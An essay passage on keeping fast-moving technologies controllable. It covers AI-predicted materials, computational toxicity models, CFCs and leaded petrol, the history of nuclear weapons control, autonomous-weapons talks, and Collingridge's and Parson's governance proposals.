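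Critics questioned whether the crystals were new or useful. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence of compounds on the list that were novel, credible and useful. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined 5,000 GNoME entries that DeepMind had released. Only 3.6 per cent used a set of elements found together in any crystal in the main experimental database since 1980, but 76.8 per cent combined their elements in familiar proportions. The sample may be unrepresentative, since DeepMind has not fully explained how it chose the entries.

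This lack of originality is mildly reassuring about hazards, since toxicologists already know what elements such as cadmium and arsenic do.

Later models design materials with properties the user specifies. MatterGen, which Microsoft published in 2025, starts with a random arrangement of atoms and adjusts it step by step towards a stable crystal. Researchers made one of the materials it proposed, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. According to *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025), the compound's measured resistance to compression was within 20 per cent of the prediction.

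MatterGen did worse on a test that Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*. They had used ordinary laboratory exploration to find a new type of crystal made of two familiar kinds of layer. Neither MatterGen nor a rival model reproduced it within the allowed number of attempts. The researchers also found that an earlier team had misidentified the structure of a related crystal, and that the mistake had spread into a database that developers use to train such models.

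### From prediction to market

A material that has been predicted but not made harms nobody, and one that exists only in a laboratory can harm only the people near it. Most people come into contact with a material only if a company sells it.

| Stage | How many | Who could be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | About 380,000 stable crystals from GNoME alone | Nobody |
| Made | Few so far; one check found 17 of GNoME's structures recently made | Laboratory staff |
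| Marketed | More than 100,000 chemicals of all kinds worldwide | Workers, customers and, if the substance lasts, everyone |

The check in the second row comes from *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025), which compared GNoME's predictions with a database of known crystals. The number is small partly because few chemists have tried to make the other predicted crystals.

Automated laboratories are meant to close this gap, but most can run only the procedures their builders planned. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can extend itself. AI agents build a virtual copy of the laboratory from photographs, practise in it, and then refine the robot's movements on real equipment. In one demonstration, the system tried different recipes for tiny cadmium sulphide crystals in a 96-well plate and measured how brightly the crystals from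 each glowed. A person supplied the starting information and approved the plan.

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a laboratory that can make powders that would spoil in air. The laboratory has worked with 19 metals in a search for better battery materials, though some of its measurements are only partly automated.

Choosing a material that someone can make is still difficult. *Material Discovery Bench*, by the company Discovered Materials, tested seven AI models on finding new materials for insulating computer chips. The best model found an average of four per run, but only one material from all the models had a plausible route to production. Newer models have since come out, so this result may be out of date.

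The last stage has changed least. *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (詹, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily*, quotes the secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society as saying that a material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from laboratory discovery to practical use. The United States aimed in 2011 to more than halve this time, and China later adopted a similar goal, but neither country has generally succeeded. Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, said he had seen no major breakthrough from AI in materials in the past five or six years. A professor at Northwestern University was more hopeful and said that alloys that once took 20 years to develop might now take six months to three years.

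If the professor is right, the delay before a material reaches the market will shrink, at least for alloys. A new alloy can often be made in existing furnaces, whereas a new kind of battery may need a new factory. AI has so far sped up the prediction of new materials far more than their sale, so most control windows in this field have probably not shortened much.

### Predicting toxicity with computers

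Toxicologists need faster methods whether or not AI brings more new substances to market. Von Borries, Beckwith and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity*, note that companies sell more than 100,000 chemicals worldwide. Earlier studies had worked out the lowest harmful dose for only a few hundred to several thousand of them.

Von Borries and colleagues trained models to estimate that dose from a molecule's structure. They converted each molecule into a list of numbers describing features such as its atoms and bonds. The models learned how these numbers related to harmful doses in animal studies, using data on 2,357 chemicals for reproductive and developmental harm and 1,845 for other non-cancer harms. The researchers measured how far off the models tended to be on chemicals with known results, and used this to give each new prediction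 a range of uncertainty.

The typical error was a factor of about four for reproductive harm and five for the other harms. For a typical chemical, the top of the 95 per cent range was about 160 times the bottom for reproductive harm and 500 times for the others. These estimates are good enough to decide which of 100,000 chemicals to test first, but they are a poor basis for setting a safe dose.

The models' predictions of high toxicity, where mistakes would matter most, tended to have wide ranges because very toxic chemicals are rare in the training data. One group, which includes many PFAS, had 444 marketed chemicals and only nine chemicals with usable data on reproductive harm. In some families, such as dioxins, a tiny change to a molecule can make it far more toxic. The typical error also rose to a factor of about 11 for metals and other compounds that the usual descriptions fit poorly,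 even after von Borries and colleagues added such compounds to the training data. Many of the crystals that GNoME and MatterGen propose are compounds of this kind.

Other models simply classify chemicals as hazardous or harmless. *HazChemNet* correctly classified 24 of 26 hazardous chemicals and 22 of 26 harmless ones that were not in its training data. Suppose it did equally well on 10,000 new chemicals, of which 100 were hazardous. It would catch about 92 of them but also flag about 1,500 harmless ones, so only about one warning in eighteen would be correct. It would still save a great deal of testing, as long as someone checked the warnings.

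Toxicity prediction models may perform worse on truly new chemicals. *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* warns that many studies split their data at random, which can put near-identical molecules in both the training set and the test set. *ToxLens* (2026) cautions that benchmark scores alone do not show how reliable a model is in practice, because the chemicals people most want to check may be quite different from those in its training data.

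Regulators accept computer predictions of toxicity within limits. European law lets a company submit a prediction in place of a test if the model is scientifically valid, suits that kind of substance and gives a result adequate for the decision. Drug regulators accept predictions from two complementary models as evidence that an impurity is unlikely to damage DNA. For harms that develop slowly, such as cancer or infertility, regulators usually still expect animal studies, and a standard cancer study in rats takes two years.

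Even a perfect model of human toxicity would have rated CFCs as safe in 1930, because they were harmless to breathe. A model predicts the kinds of harm that appear in its data, and records of poisonings could not have shown what CFCs would do in the stratosphere. PFAS show that data can also be missing because a company has withheld them. For both groups of chemicals, persistence in the environment would have been a better warning than toxicity.

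### How often a chemical could cause a global catastrophe

An ordinary product could threaten the whole world by accident only if it lasted long enough to spread everywhere, damaged something that nearly all people depend on, and went unnoticed until a great deal of it had escaped. Very few substances are likely to meet all three conditions. Explosives and other military materials raise different questions because their makers intend the harm.

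Unregulated CFCs would have done enormous damage to health, crops and sea life, though it is unclear whether they would have put civilisation at risk. In 2009, scientists led by Paul Newman at NASA published a simulation of a world that had never regulated CFCs. By 2065, two-thirds of its ozone layer was gone, and the summer sun in cities such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes.

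The damage to the ozone layer could also have happened much sooner. Midgley's team chose chlorine for reasons unrelated to ozone, and bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought that if industry had used bromine compounds instead, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

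PFAS have spread as widely as CFCs, and leaded petrol harmed children in many countries. Both did serious damage on a huge scale without threatening civilisation. Most harmful chemicals do much less damage.

One near-catastrophe among more than 100,000 marketed chemicals suggests a rate of about one in 100,000, but the true rate could be several times higher or far lower because this estimate rests on a single case. If AI helped companies market another 100,000 chemicals, simple extrapolation would predict about one more case like CFCs. That is probably too pessimistic, because many new products would be variations on old ones and chemists now check for ozone damage, though not for harms that nobody has thought of.

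## Weapons science

The designers of a weapon intend its harm and usually know roughly how bad it will be before they build anything. By contrast, nobody intended leaded petrol to harm children or spray cans to thin the ozone layer, so scientists had to discover those harms. Weapons are difficult to control for other reasons, even before any army or industry depends on them. A government that gives up a weapon may face a rival that has kept it, and neither can easily check on the other because both work in secret.

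### From fission to the first test

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split and released a great deal of energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933 and saw that fission might make a bomb possible.

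In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing research on nuclear chain reactions. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, meaning about 10 per cent. Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back his results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its own that spring. In late April two chemists in Hamburg told the German army that fission might lead to an explosive far more powerful than any other.

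In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Birmingham, told the British government that an atomic bomb was feasible. They expected its radioactivity to go on killing people after the explosion, and thought no one could use it without killing large numbers of civilians. They saw no defence except the threat to strike back with the same weapon. More than five years before the first test, people already knew enough about the hazard to act on it.

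American physicists began to withhold their papers in 1940. Two years later Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing in the journals. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. It began out of fear of a German bomb, but by the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. The others tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

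### The Franck Report and the Baruch Plan

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the US government a report on what the bomb would do to world politics. They argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because scientists in other countries already knew the basic facts. They expected that without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the weapon. They thought other countries would then need three or four years to catch up.

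Franck and his colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of many countries. Governments could then agree to ration uranium or to track every pound mined. Four senior physicists advising the government, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the American test.

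That was a good forecast, though Soviet spies helped it come true. Making it required a sensible view of what rivals knew and would want, but no new physics.

The first serious attempt at control came in 1946, when a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants itself. Inspectors would not have to guess whether a national plant was making electricity or bombs. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June, adding punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and then work out the controls.

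While the delegates argued, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and Soviet scientists were building their first reactor. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further.

### Whether control was ever easy

Nuclear weapons were hard to control in 1946 even though they were barely entrenched. The United States owned all of the world's bombs, about nine, and no industry and hardly any military planning depended on them. But whichever side moved first, by disarming or by opening its territory to inspectors, would be vulnerable if the other cheated. Stalin had also ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, so he may never have intended to accept any control plan.

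The earlier opportunities had different problems. The publishing pause of 1939 would have required little sacrifice and involved only a few laboratories, but the danger was still speculative. It would also have had to include scientists in Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had already published the discovery. Perhaps the best opportunity came in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was built and to discuss how to control it. They refused. Telling Stalin would have meant trusting an ally they expected to become a rival.

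There was probably never an easy time to control nuclear weapons. People knew the main harm in time, which contradicts Collingridge's first premise. Control was also hard when almost nothing depended on the technology, which changes his second. In some respects it got easier later. After the Cuban missile crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962, they agreed to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere, and in 1968 they signed a treaty to keep other countries from getting the bomb. But nuclear weapons also became entrenched. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads, and alliances and careers depended on them.

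Collingridge's argument works better for unintended effects. In 1954 an American bomb exploded at Bikini with two and a half times the expected force and covered a Japanese fishing boat in fallout. Designers had known for decades what one bomb would do to a city when scientists first warned, in the early 1980s, that thousands might cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. By then the arsenals were close to their peak.

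Faster research would have left even less time for diplomacy. At ten times the historical speed, the path from the discovery of fission to the first test would have taken about as long as the negotiations over Baruch's plan. But research was only part of the work. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending, and most of the money went on huge plants to produce the nuclear material. Better design tools might have saved months, but they could not have replaced those plants. The need for such plants is still the main reason governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons even though the basic physics is in textbooks.

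### AI in the nuclear laboratories

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Its laboratories maintain the existing weapons through calculations and smaller experiments, work that AI might well speed up. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado, then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world, was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Los Alamos shares the machine with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories.

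The laboratory named two uses: studying how plutonium ages and ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats. The agency in charge of the three laboratories said it was already using its computers to support AI in analysing measurements, improving experimental design and running its facilities. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* connects the plutonium research to the nuclear stockpile. Plutonium changes slowly as it decays, and engineers need to know how long the old parts will stay reliable.

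The laboratories also have supercomputers that can simulate nuclear reactions and the effects of weapons in great detail, which produces new data for training AI systems, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. AI developers usually lack such a resource. It partly relieves the shortage of data that limits AI in other fields, though a model trained on simulations will also learn their errors.

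None of the disclosed uses involves designing a new kind of weapon. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government would be unlikely to announce such work, and outsiders cannot measure how much AI has sped up work on a classified machine. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US national laboratories*, OpenAI promises "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. These reviewers may be able to stop a reckless project. But OpenAI also presents the work as part of its commitment to national security, and the public cannot check what the reviewers approve.

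### Explosives and toxic molecules

Chemists also use AI to search for energetic materials, the explosives and propellants that release chemical energy quickly. In 2018 Daniel Elton and colleagues at the University of Maryland trained models on 109 known compounds to predict properties such as the energy a compound would release. Such models can help chemists choose which few candidates to test. Datasets this small are typical of the field because measurements are expensive and dangerous, and armed forces keep many of them secret.

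A better chemical explosive would matter to soldiers, but it would not create a new kind of catastrophe, because the energy in chemical bonds limits its power. Fission releases millions of times more energy per kilogram. Armed forces are also slow to adopt new explosives. A US Navy laboratory first made one of the most powerful in the 1980s, and forty years later armies still rarely use it, largely because it is expensive.

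Toxic chemicals cause more concern. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company reported that a model they normally used to avoid toxic molecules could generate them instead. The output included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted to be at least as poisonous. The researchers had not expected this to be so easy, and their warning became one of the best-known about the misuse of AI in science.

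The researchers in the 2022 demonstration did not make or test any of the new molecules. Predicted toxicities are often several times too high or too low, and many molecules that look plausible on a screen are unstable or impractical to make. Turning a poison into a weapon is also difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, and it did not need a new molecule because it used a nerve agent that governments had known about for decades. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured many others, but it could have killed far more if the cult had made and spread the poison competently. The 2022 demonstration is therefore much stronger evidence of how easily people can find designs than of how easily they can carry out an attack.

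The law on chemical weapons covers new molecules unusually well. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists. Lawmakers therefore don't have to update the ban for each new chemical, but inspectors still have to keep up with new chemistry because they use the lists to decide where to look first.

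The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is responsible for the treaty. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its scientific advisers concluded that tools which speed up legitimate chemistry could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design or alter toxic chemicals. They focused particularly on automated laboratories, which are still most common in advanced research but are becoming easier to buy and to operate remotely. A secret programme has traditionally needed skilled chemists and a building for them to work in, both of which can attract notice. If machines replace some of the chemists and customers can order experiments remotely, inspectors may lose some of the signs they have learned to look for.

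The advisers want the organisation to develop new signs of misuse and share them with governments. Because the technology changes too fast for any single review to be enough, they also recommend continuous monitoring and practical exercises, which is in line with Collingridge's thinking. These measures will only help if the organisation can hire people who understand both AI and chemistry, and the advisers admit that it needs more of this expertise.

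### Weapons that do not exist yet

MacAskill and Moorhouse list four kinds of highly destructive technology that very fast progress might bring. They do not rank them, though some are much more speculative than others.

| Technology | What exists | What is missing | How speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger nuclear arsenals | The weapons, and factories to make them | An industrial base many times today's size, and a decision to use it this way | Technically very little, but the growth is speculative |
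| New bioweapons | Dangerous natural and altered pathogens | One pathogen that combines fast spread, long dormancy and near-total lethality | Moderately |
| Swarms of tiny lethal drones | Larger armed drones, and flying robots the size of a bee | Enough power, range and guidance in something that small | Moderately to highly |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Natural molecular machines inside cells | A general-purpose machine that builds almost any stable structure atom by atom | Very highly |

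Among the weapons risks, the growth of nuclear arsenals is the easiest to overlook because it requires no invention. The explosive power of the world's weapons grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if robots largely ran the economy, arsenals could again expand by about as much as the economy grew. They consider a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals. Many climate scientists disagree. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. If they are right, larger arsenals would add less to the danger than MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose, because existing arsenals are already large enough to cause a catastrophe.

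Power and targeting limit weapons made from insect-sized drones more than space does. Ten billion drones the size of a large beetle, more than one for every person alive, would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, at about 16 cubic centimetres each. But the smallest flying robots that researchers have demonstrated mostly drew their power from outside, for example through a wire, and finding a particular person in a distant city is much harder than flying. The concern about cost is better founded, since building a swarm of ordinary drones is currently much cheaper than defending against one.

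Atomically precise manufacturing is the same idea as molecular manufacturing, which enthusiasts in the 2000s expected to arrive soon. Cells prove that some molecular machines are possible, but not that anyone could build one that makes almost anything. A government that wrote detailed rules for such a machine now would mostly be guessing.

A new technology can also make war more likely without being very destructive itself. Suppose a nuclear-armed country is about to complete an effective missile defence. Its rivals would soon be unable to retaliate against an attack, so they might be tempted to strike before the system is ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself endanger others. Rapid progress makes it worse because a lead of a year or two could then give a country as much advantage as a lead of decades does now.

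### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets with little or no human control. They are the best current test of whether countries can agree on limits to a weapon while it is still new. Talks began when these weapons were mostly a prospect, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in each of the next three years.

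Campaigners had a good precedent in the same convention's ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments adopted in 1995, before such weapons were widely used. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, cites the ban in its case for early limits on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026). But the ban required armies to give up little, because they could keep their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and few commanders thought they needed to blind people permanently.

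Autonomy is useful in war because a drone that can find its own target can keep going after the enemy has jammed its radio link. It is also hard to define and inspect. Two drones may look identical even if only one needs a human operator, and a software update can remove that need. American officials have long argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that more accurate targeting could spare civilians. Both points have some force, but neither explains how anyone would know whether another country was following the rules.

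In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

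*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is hardly neutral, but his account is detailed. A majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the Saturday, the draft no longer specified whether the result would be binding, though it still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later, the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

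Nations at the UN talks on AI weapons finally agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus within two years, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country had helped propose real negotiations, was less pleased. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," he said, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

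Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. According to ABC News, activists say that autonomous drones have so far appeared only in some places and not on a wide scale. If so, it may still be possible to control them, though nobody can say for how long.

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, an internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Geneva talks are due to finish about a year after that. The new command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, the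 secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress passes no law.

The memo also told the armed services to set up career paths in robotics, which is an early step toward entrenchment. In ten years, some officers may have spent their whole careers with autonomous weapons, and some contractors may depend on selling them. Any limit would then have to overcome their objections as well as the fear of rivals. A ban on some uses, such as attacks on people without human approval, might still be possible at that point because armies could keep most of the equipment.

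### How states have limited some weapons

The record of weapons control is better than the history of 1946 might suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's total has fallen from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

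Deterrence explains part of this, since leaders who expect retaliation have a strong reason to hold back. But it works only against attackers who can be found and have something to lose, which describes a government with cities and an army much better than a small group with a stolen design. Fear also pushed governments towards agreements, though usually after a scare like the Cuban missile crisis, and a faster arms race might not leave time to recover from one.

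The agreements lasted because governments could verify compliance. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests partly because they could not agree on how to tell these from earthquakes. By 1996 better instruments had made it practical to monitor a complete ban, and a worldwide network of stations has since detected every nuclear test that North Korea announced. The complete ban has still not come into force, because several countries have not ratified it. The 1972 convention against biological weapons, by contrast, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for years after signing it.

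Rivalry between states can also undo weapons limits that had seemed settled for decades. The last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty banning landmines because they fear a Russian attack.

AI may make cheating on weapons treaties easier to detect. In 2023 a US State Department advisory board concluded that AI could improve the early detection of hostile nuclear programmes, but was also likely to lower the barriers to chemical and biological weapons (Nextgov, *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster*, 2023). The chemical weapons treaty's advisers suggest that AI could turn decades of countries' declarations into searchable records and flag inconsistent figures. They also suggest it could study satellite images before an inspection and combine readings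 from several sensors, while people make the final judgement.

These methods work best on large, hard-to-move things, such as plants that make nuclear material. They would find a design on a laptop only by luck. For automated armies, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries might one day build their AI systems so that each could verify that the other's forces would obey a treaty. Nobody has done this, and each country would first have to let the other examine some of its most secret software.

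Better monitoring can also frighten the country being watched. Nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers help keep the peace because an enemy cannot find them all, so their owners don't need to fire first in a crisis. An AI system that located them reliably would be excellent for checking a treaty on missile numbers, but an attacker could also use it to target them.

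## Choices that keep control possible when innovation is fast

Each way of keeping technology under control changes one of the three times in the model of the usable window. Better assessment brings forward the year when people know enough to act (K). Reversible designs and stronger defences push back the year when action stops working (C). Faster institutions shorten the response time (R). Most of these measures also have drawbacks.

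In that model's original case, the control window was six years. If AI speeds up invention and hazard research equally, the window shrinks by the same factor.

| Speed of invention and hazard research | Longest response that still fits in the window |
|---|---|
| As in the original case | 6 years |
| Twice as fast | 3 years |
| Four times as fast | 18 months |
| Ten times as fast | about 7 months |

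Even the brief study of leaded petrol in 1925 took seven months. At the highest speed of innovation, a remedy must therefore either be in place before the hazard appears or take effect within weeks.

### Collingridge's criteria

Collingridge offered several ways to keep a technology controllable, and four of them can guide a choice between designs. The first is to keep options open by not relying on a single technology. Genus and Stirling read this as advice to governments not to favour one technology with subsidies or tax breaks. The second is to prefer small units with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. The third is to choose designs that tolerate error, so that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly. The fourth is to keep the cost of correction low.

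Collingridge also distinguished corrigibility from controllability, which is how well, how cheaply and how soon society can change a technology's direction. A car maker that can replace a faulty brake within a week has a corrigible product, but a city built around cars still can't easily change how its people travel.

None of the criteria requires a forecast. A buyer can find out today how long a plant takes to build and what it would cost to close, without knowing what harm it might do. The criteria mainly push back C. They apply when people first choose a technology, so they don't depend on a quick response later.

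Collingridge concluded that people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. Genus and Stirling note that problems such as climate change seem to need large changes quickly. They reply that small steps can add up to a radical change, but admit that some tension remains. Preparing for engineered viruses raises the same problem, since a vaccine factory is large and takes a long time to build. In 2020 the US government partly got around this by backing six Covid vaccines of three types and paying for manufacturing before the trials had finished. American regulators never authorised two of the six, but the country had others to use.

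### Download or monitored service

Suppose a research group has trained a biological design model, which proposes genetic sequences with the properties a user asks for. The group can publish the model for anyone to download, or run it as a service on its own computers and check who uses it and for what.

| Criterion | Download | Monitored service |
|---|---|---|
| Keep options open | The group can never withdraw it | The group can restrict it, close it or publish the model later |
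| Small units, low fixed costs | Any laboratory with suitable computers can run it | Someone must pay for computers, staff and checks |
| Tolerate error | Misuse may go unnoticed until it does harm | Records may reveal misuse, and one fix reaches every user |
| Low cost of correction | Nobody can correct all the copies | Low for the group, higher for laboratories that depend on the service |

The download does better only on the second criterion, which doesn't help if the concern is a single user who doesn't want to stop. If a model has a real chance of helping someone make a dangerous virus, the group should give more weight to being able to withdraw the model.

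A developer that runs an AI model as a service can still publish it later, but can't recall it once people have downloaded it. Suppose publishing the model openly would be worth £10 million a year more to science than running it as a service, so waiting two years to publish costs £20 million. Suppose also that a dangerous model would cause £5 billion of damage once published, and that testing during those two years would reveal any danger. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.4 per cent. These figures are invented, and two years of testing might miss the danger, but the example shows why a small chance of a large, permanent loss can justify a delay.

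Many scientists have good reasons to prefer downloading a model. They can examine how it works, train it further on their own data, and keep using it if its developers lose interest. A service gives its owner power over a whole field, and a laboratory in a poor country may be refused access or unable to pay. Collingridge, who distrusted large organisations, would have shared this concern. However, a public body could run the service instead, decide who gets access, and hear appeals from researchers it turns away. Most biological models are also harmless enough to publish.

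When innovation speeds up, the owner of a monitored AI service can still respond quickly, because cutting off a user takes only minutes. But the service protects the public only until someone steals the model or publishes an equally capable one. If other developers are two years behind, that protection lasts two years, or one year if they start working twice as fast.

### Disciplined speculation

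Parson expects more of the hard cases in future because human activity is putting pressure on natural systems that scientists have not fully explored, and because the effects of powerful general technologies depend more on how people choose to use them. His first proposal in *Social Control of Technological Risks* is to make careful speculation about such risks respectable, so that assessors can explore them without waiting for proof. He wants assessors to state their uncertainty, in numbers if possible, and not to let the worst cases dominate their assessments.

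One way to impose that discipline is to write down every step between the invention and the harm. A scenario that needs five independent steps, each with an even chance, has a probability of about 3 per cent, even though no single step looks unlikely. Critics can then challenge the weakest step, and researchers can look for a safe experiment to test it. The specialists who warned about mirror life did something similar.

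Nordmann's complaint applies here because a panel that may discuss anything could spend its time on things that will never exist. Companies might also invent dangers in a rival's product. Requiring the panel to end each inquiry by naming a test, a cheap precaution or a reason to drop the subject can limit both problems.

This proposal brings K forward, and much of it should still work when innovation speeds up, because AI can help with the reading and with finding objections. The number of inventions is a bigger problem. A panel that can examine fifty a year will need a quick way to choose among five thousand, and it could start with those that persist, reproduce or are easy to copy.

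### Early controls and what they might cost

Parson's second proposal is to adopt early controls that regulators can later tighten or loosen. Governments might restrict research likely to produce dangerous abilities that would be hard to control, or ban particular uses in advance. Starting the response before the evidence is complete saves time later.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) explain in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* how waiting for evidence can weaken the case for acting. Closing borders does the most good before an infection has spread, when officials know the least about it. A few months later they know much more, but closing borders may achieve very little. Kolt and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI systems, but it fits anything that spreads by itself or by copying.

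Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, makes a well-known argument against early control. He defends "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a strong case that they will do serious harm. He argues that basing policy on worst-case scenarios also prevents the best-case ones. This loss goes unnoticed because the inventions are never made.

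The history of recombinant DNA supports his objection. A permanent ban in 1974 would have seemed prudent, but it would have prevented the hepatitis B vaccine that yeast cells now produce. The objection is stronger when innovation speeds up, because if a field can do ten years of work in one, a one-year pause delays ten years of discoveries.

His argument works best for products that people can withdraw. If governments mistakenly ban a useful solvent for three years, the loss may be serious, but it ends when they lift the ban. They cannot recall a virus after mistakenly allowing its release. Early control therefore makes most sense for the few hazards that spread or copy themselves, and it should cover only the dangerous branch of a field, as the pause before Asilomar did.

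This reply works only if governments loosen controls, and they often don't. Regulations can become entrenched much as technologies do. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because sonic booms disturbed people below. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so manufacturers gained nothing by designing quieter aircraft. It stood for more than fifty years, until a presidential order in June 2025 called for its repeal. An expiry date helps because officials then have to justify keeping a rule, but lobbyists also know exactly when to apply pressure.

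### Delegating to experts

Parson would also give more authority to technically competent bodies, including some power to decide which technologies a rule covers, a power legislatures usually keep. This would shorten R, because an agency can change a definition faster than a parliament can pass a law.

American drug law has worked partly like this for decades. When the government bans a drug, illegal manufacturers often alter the molecule slightly and sell the result. Since 1984 the government has been able to ban a new drug temporarily if it poses an imminent hazard, after only 30 days' notice. The ban now lasts two years and can be extended for a third. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a group of chemicals related to the opioid fentanyl, including ones nobody had yet made.

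A 30-day response would fit even the shortest window in the table. But scientists complained that the ban also covered harmless molecules and possible overdose treatments, making them harder to study. Congress extended the temporary ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025. The promised second look at the evidence was much weaker than the agency's quick first response.

Delegation also raises the question of who makes decisions and who they answer to. Collingridge thought that learning by trial and error needed many groups to share power, each with a veto. He wanted to rely less on experts, while Parson wants to give them more authority. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for never explaining how to identify everyone a technology might affect, or how to give those people influence against stronger interests. They conclude that "the most responsible way to govern innovation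 is by democracy itself". Parson acknowledges that his proposals raise problems of accountability and democratic legitimacy, and that companies would need some way to challenge decisions. He presents the proposals as a middle course between regulation that increasingly fails and calls for outright bans.

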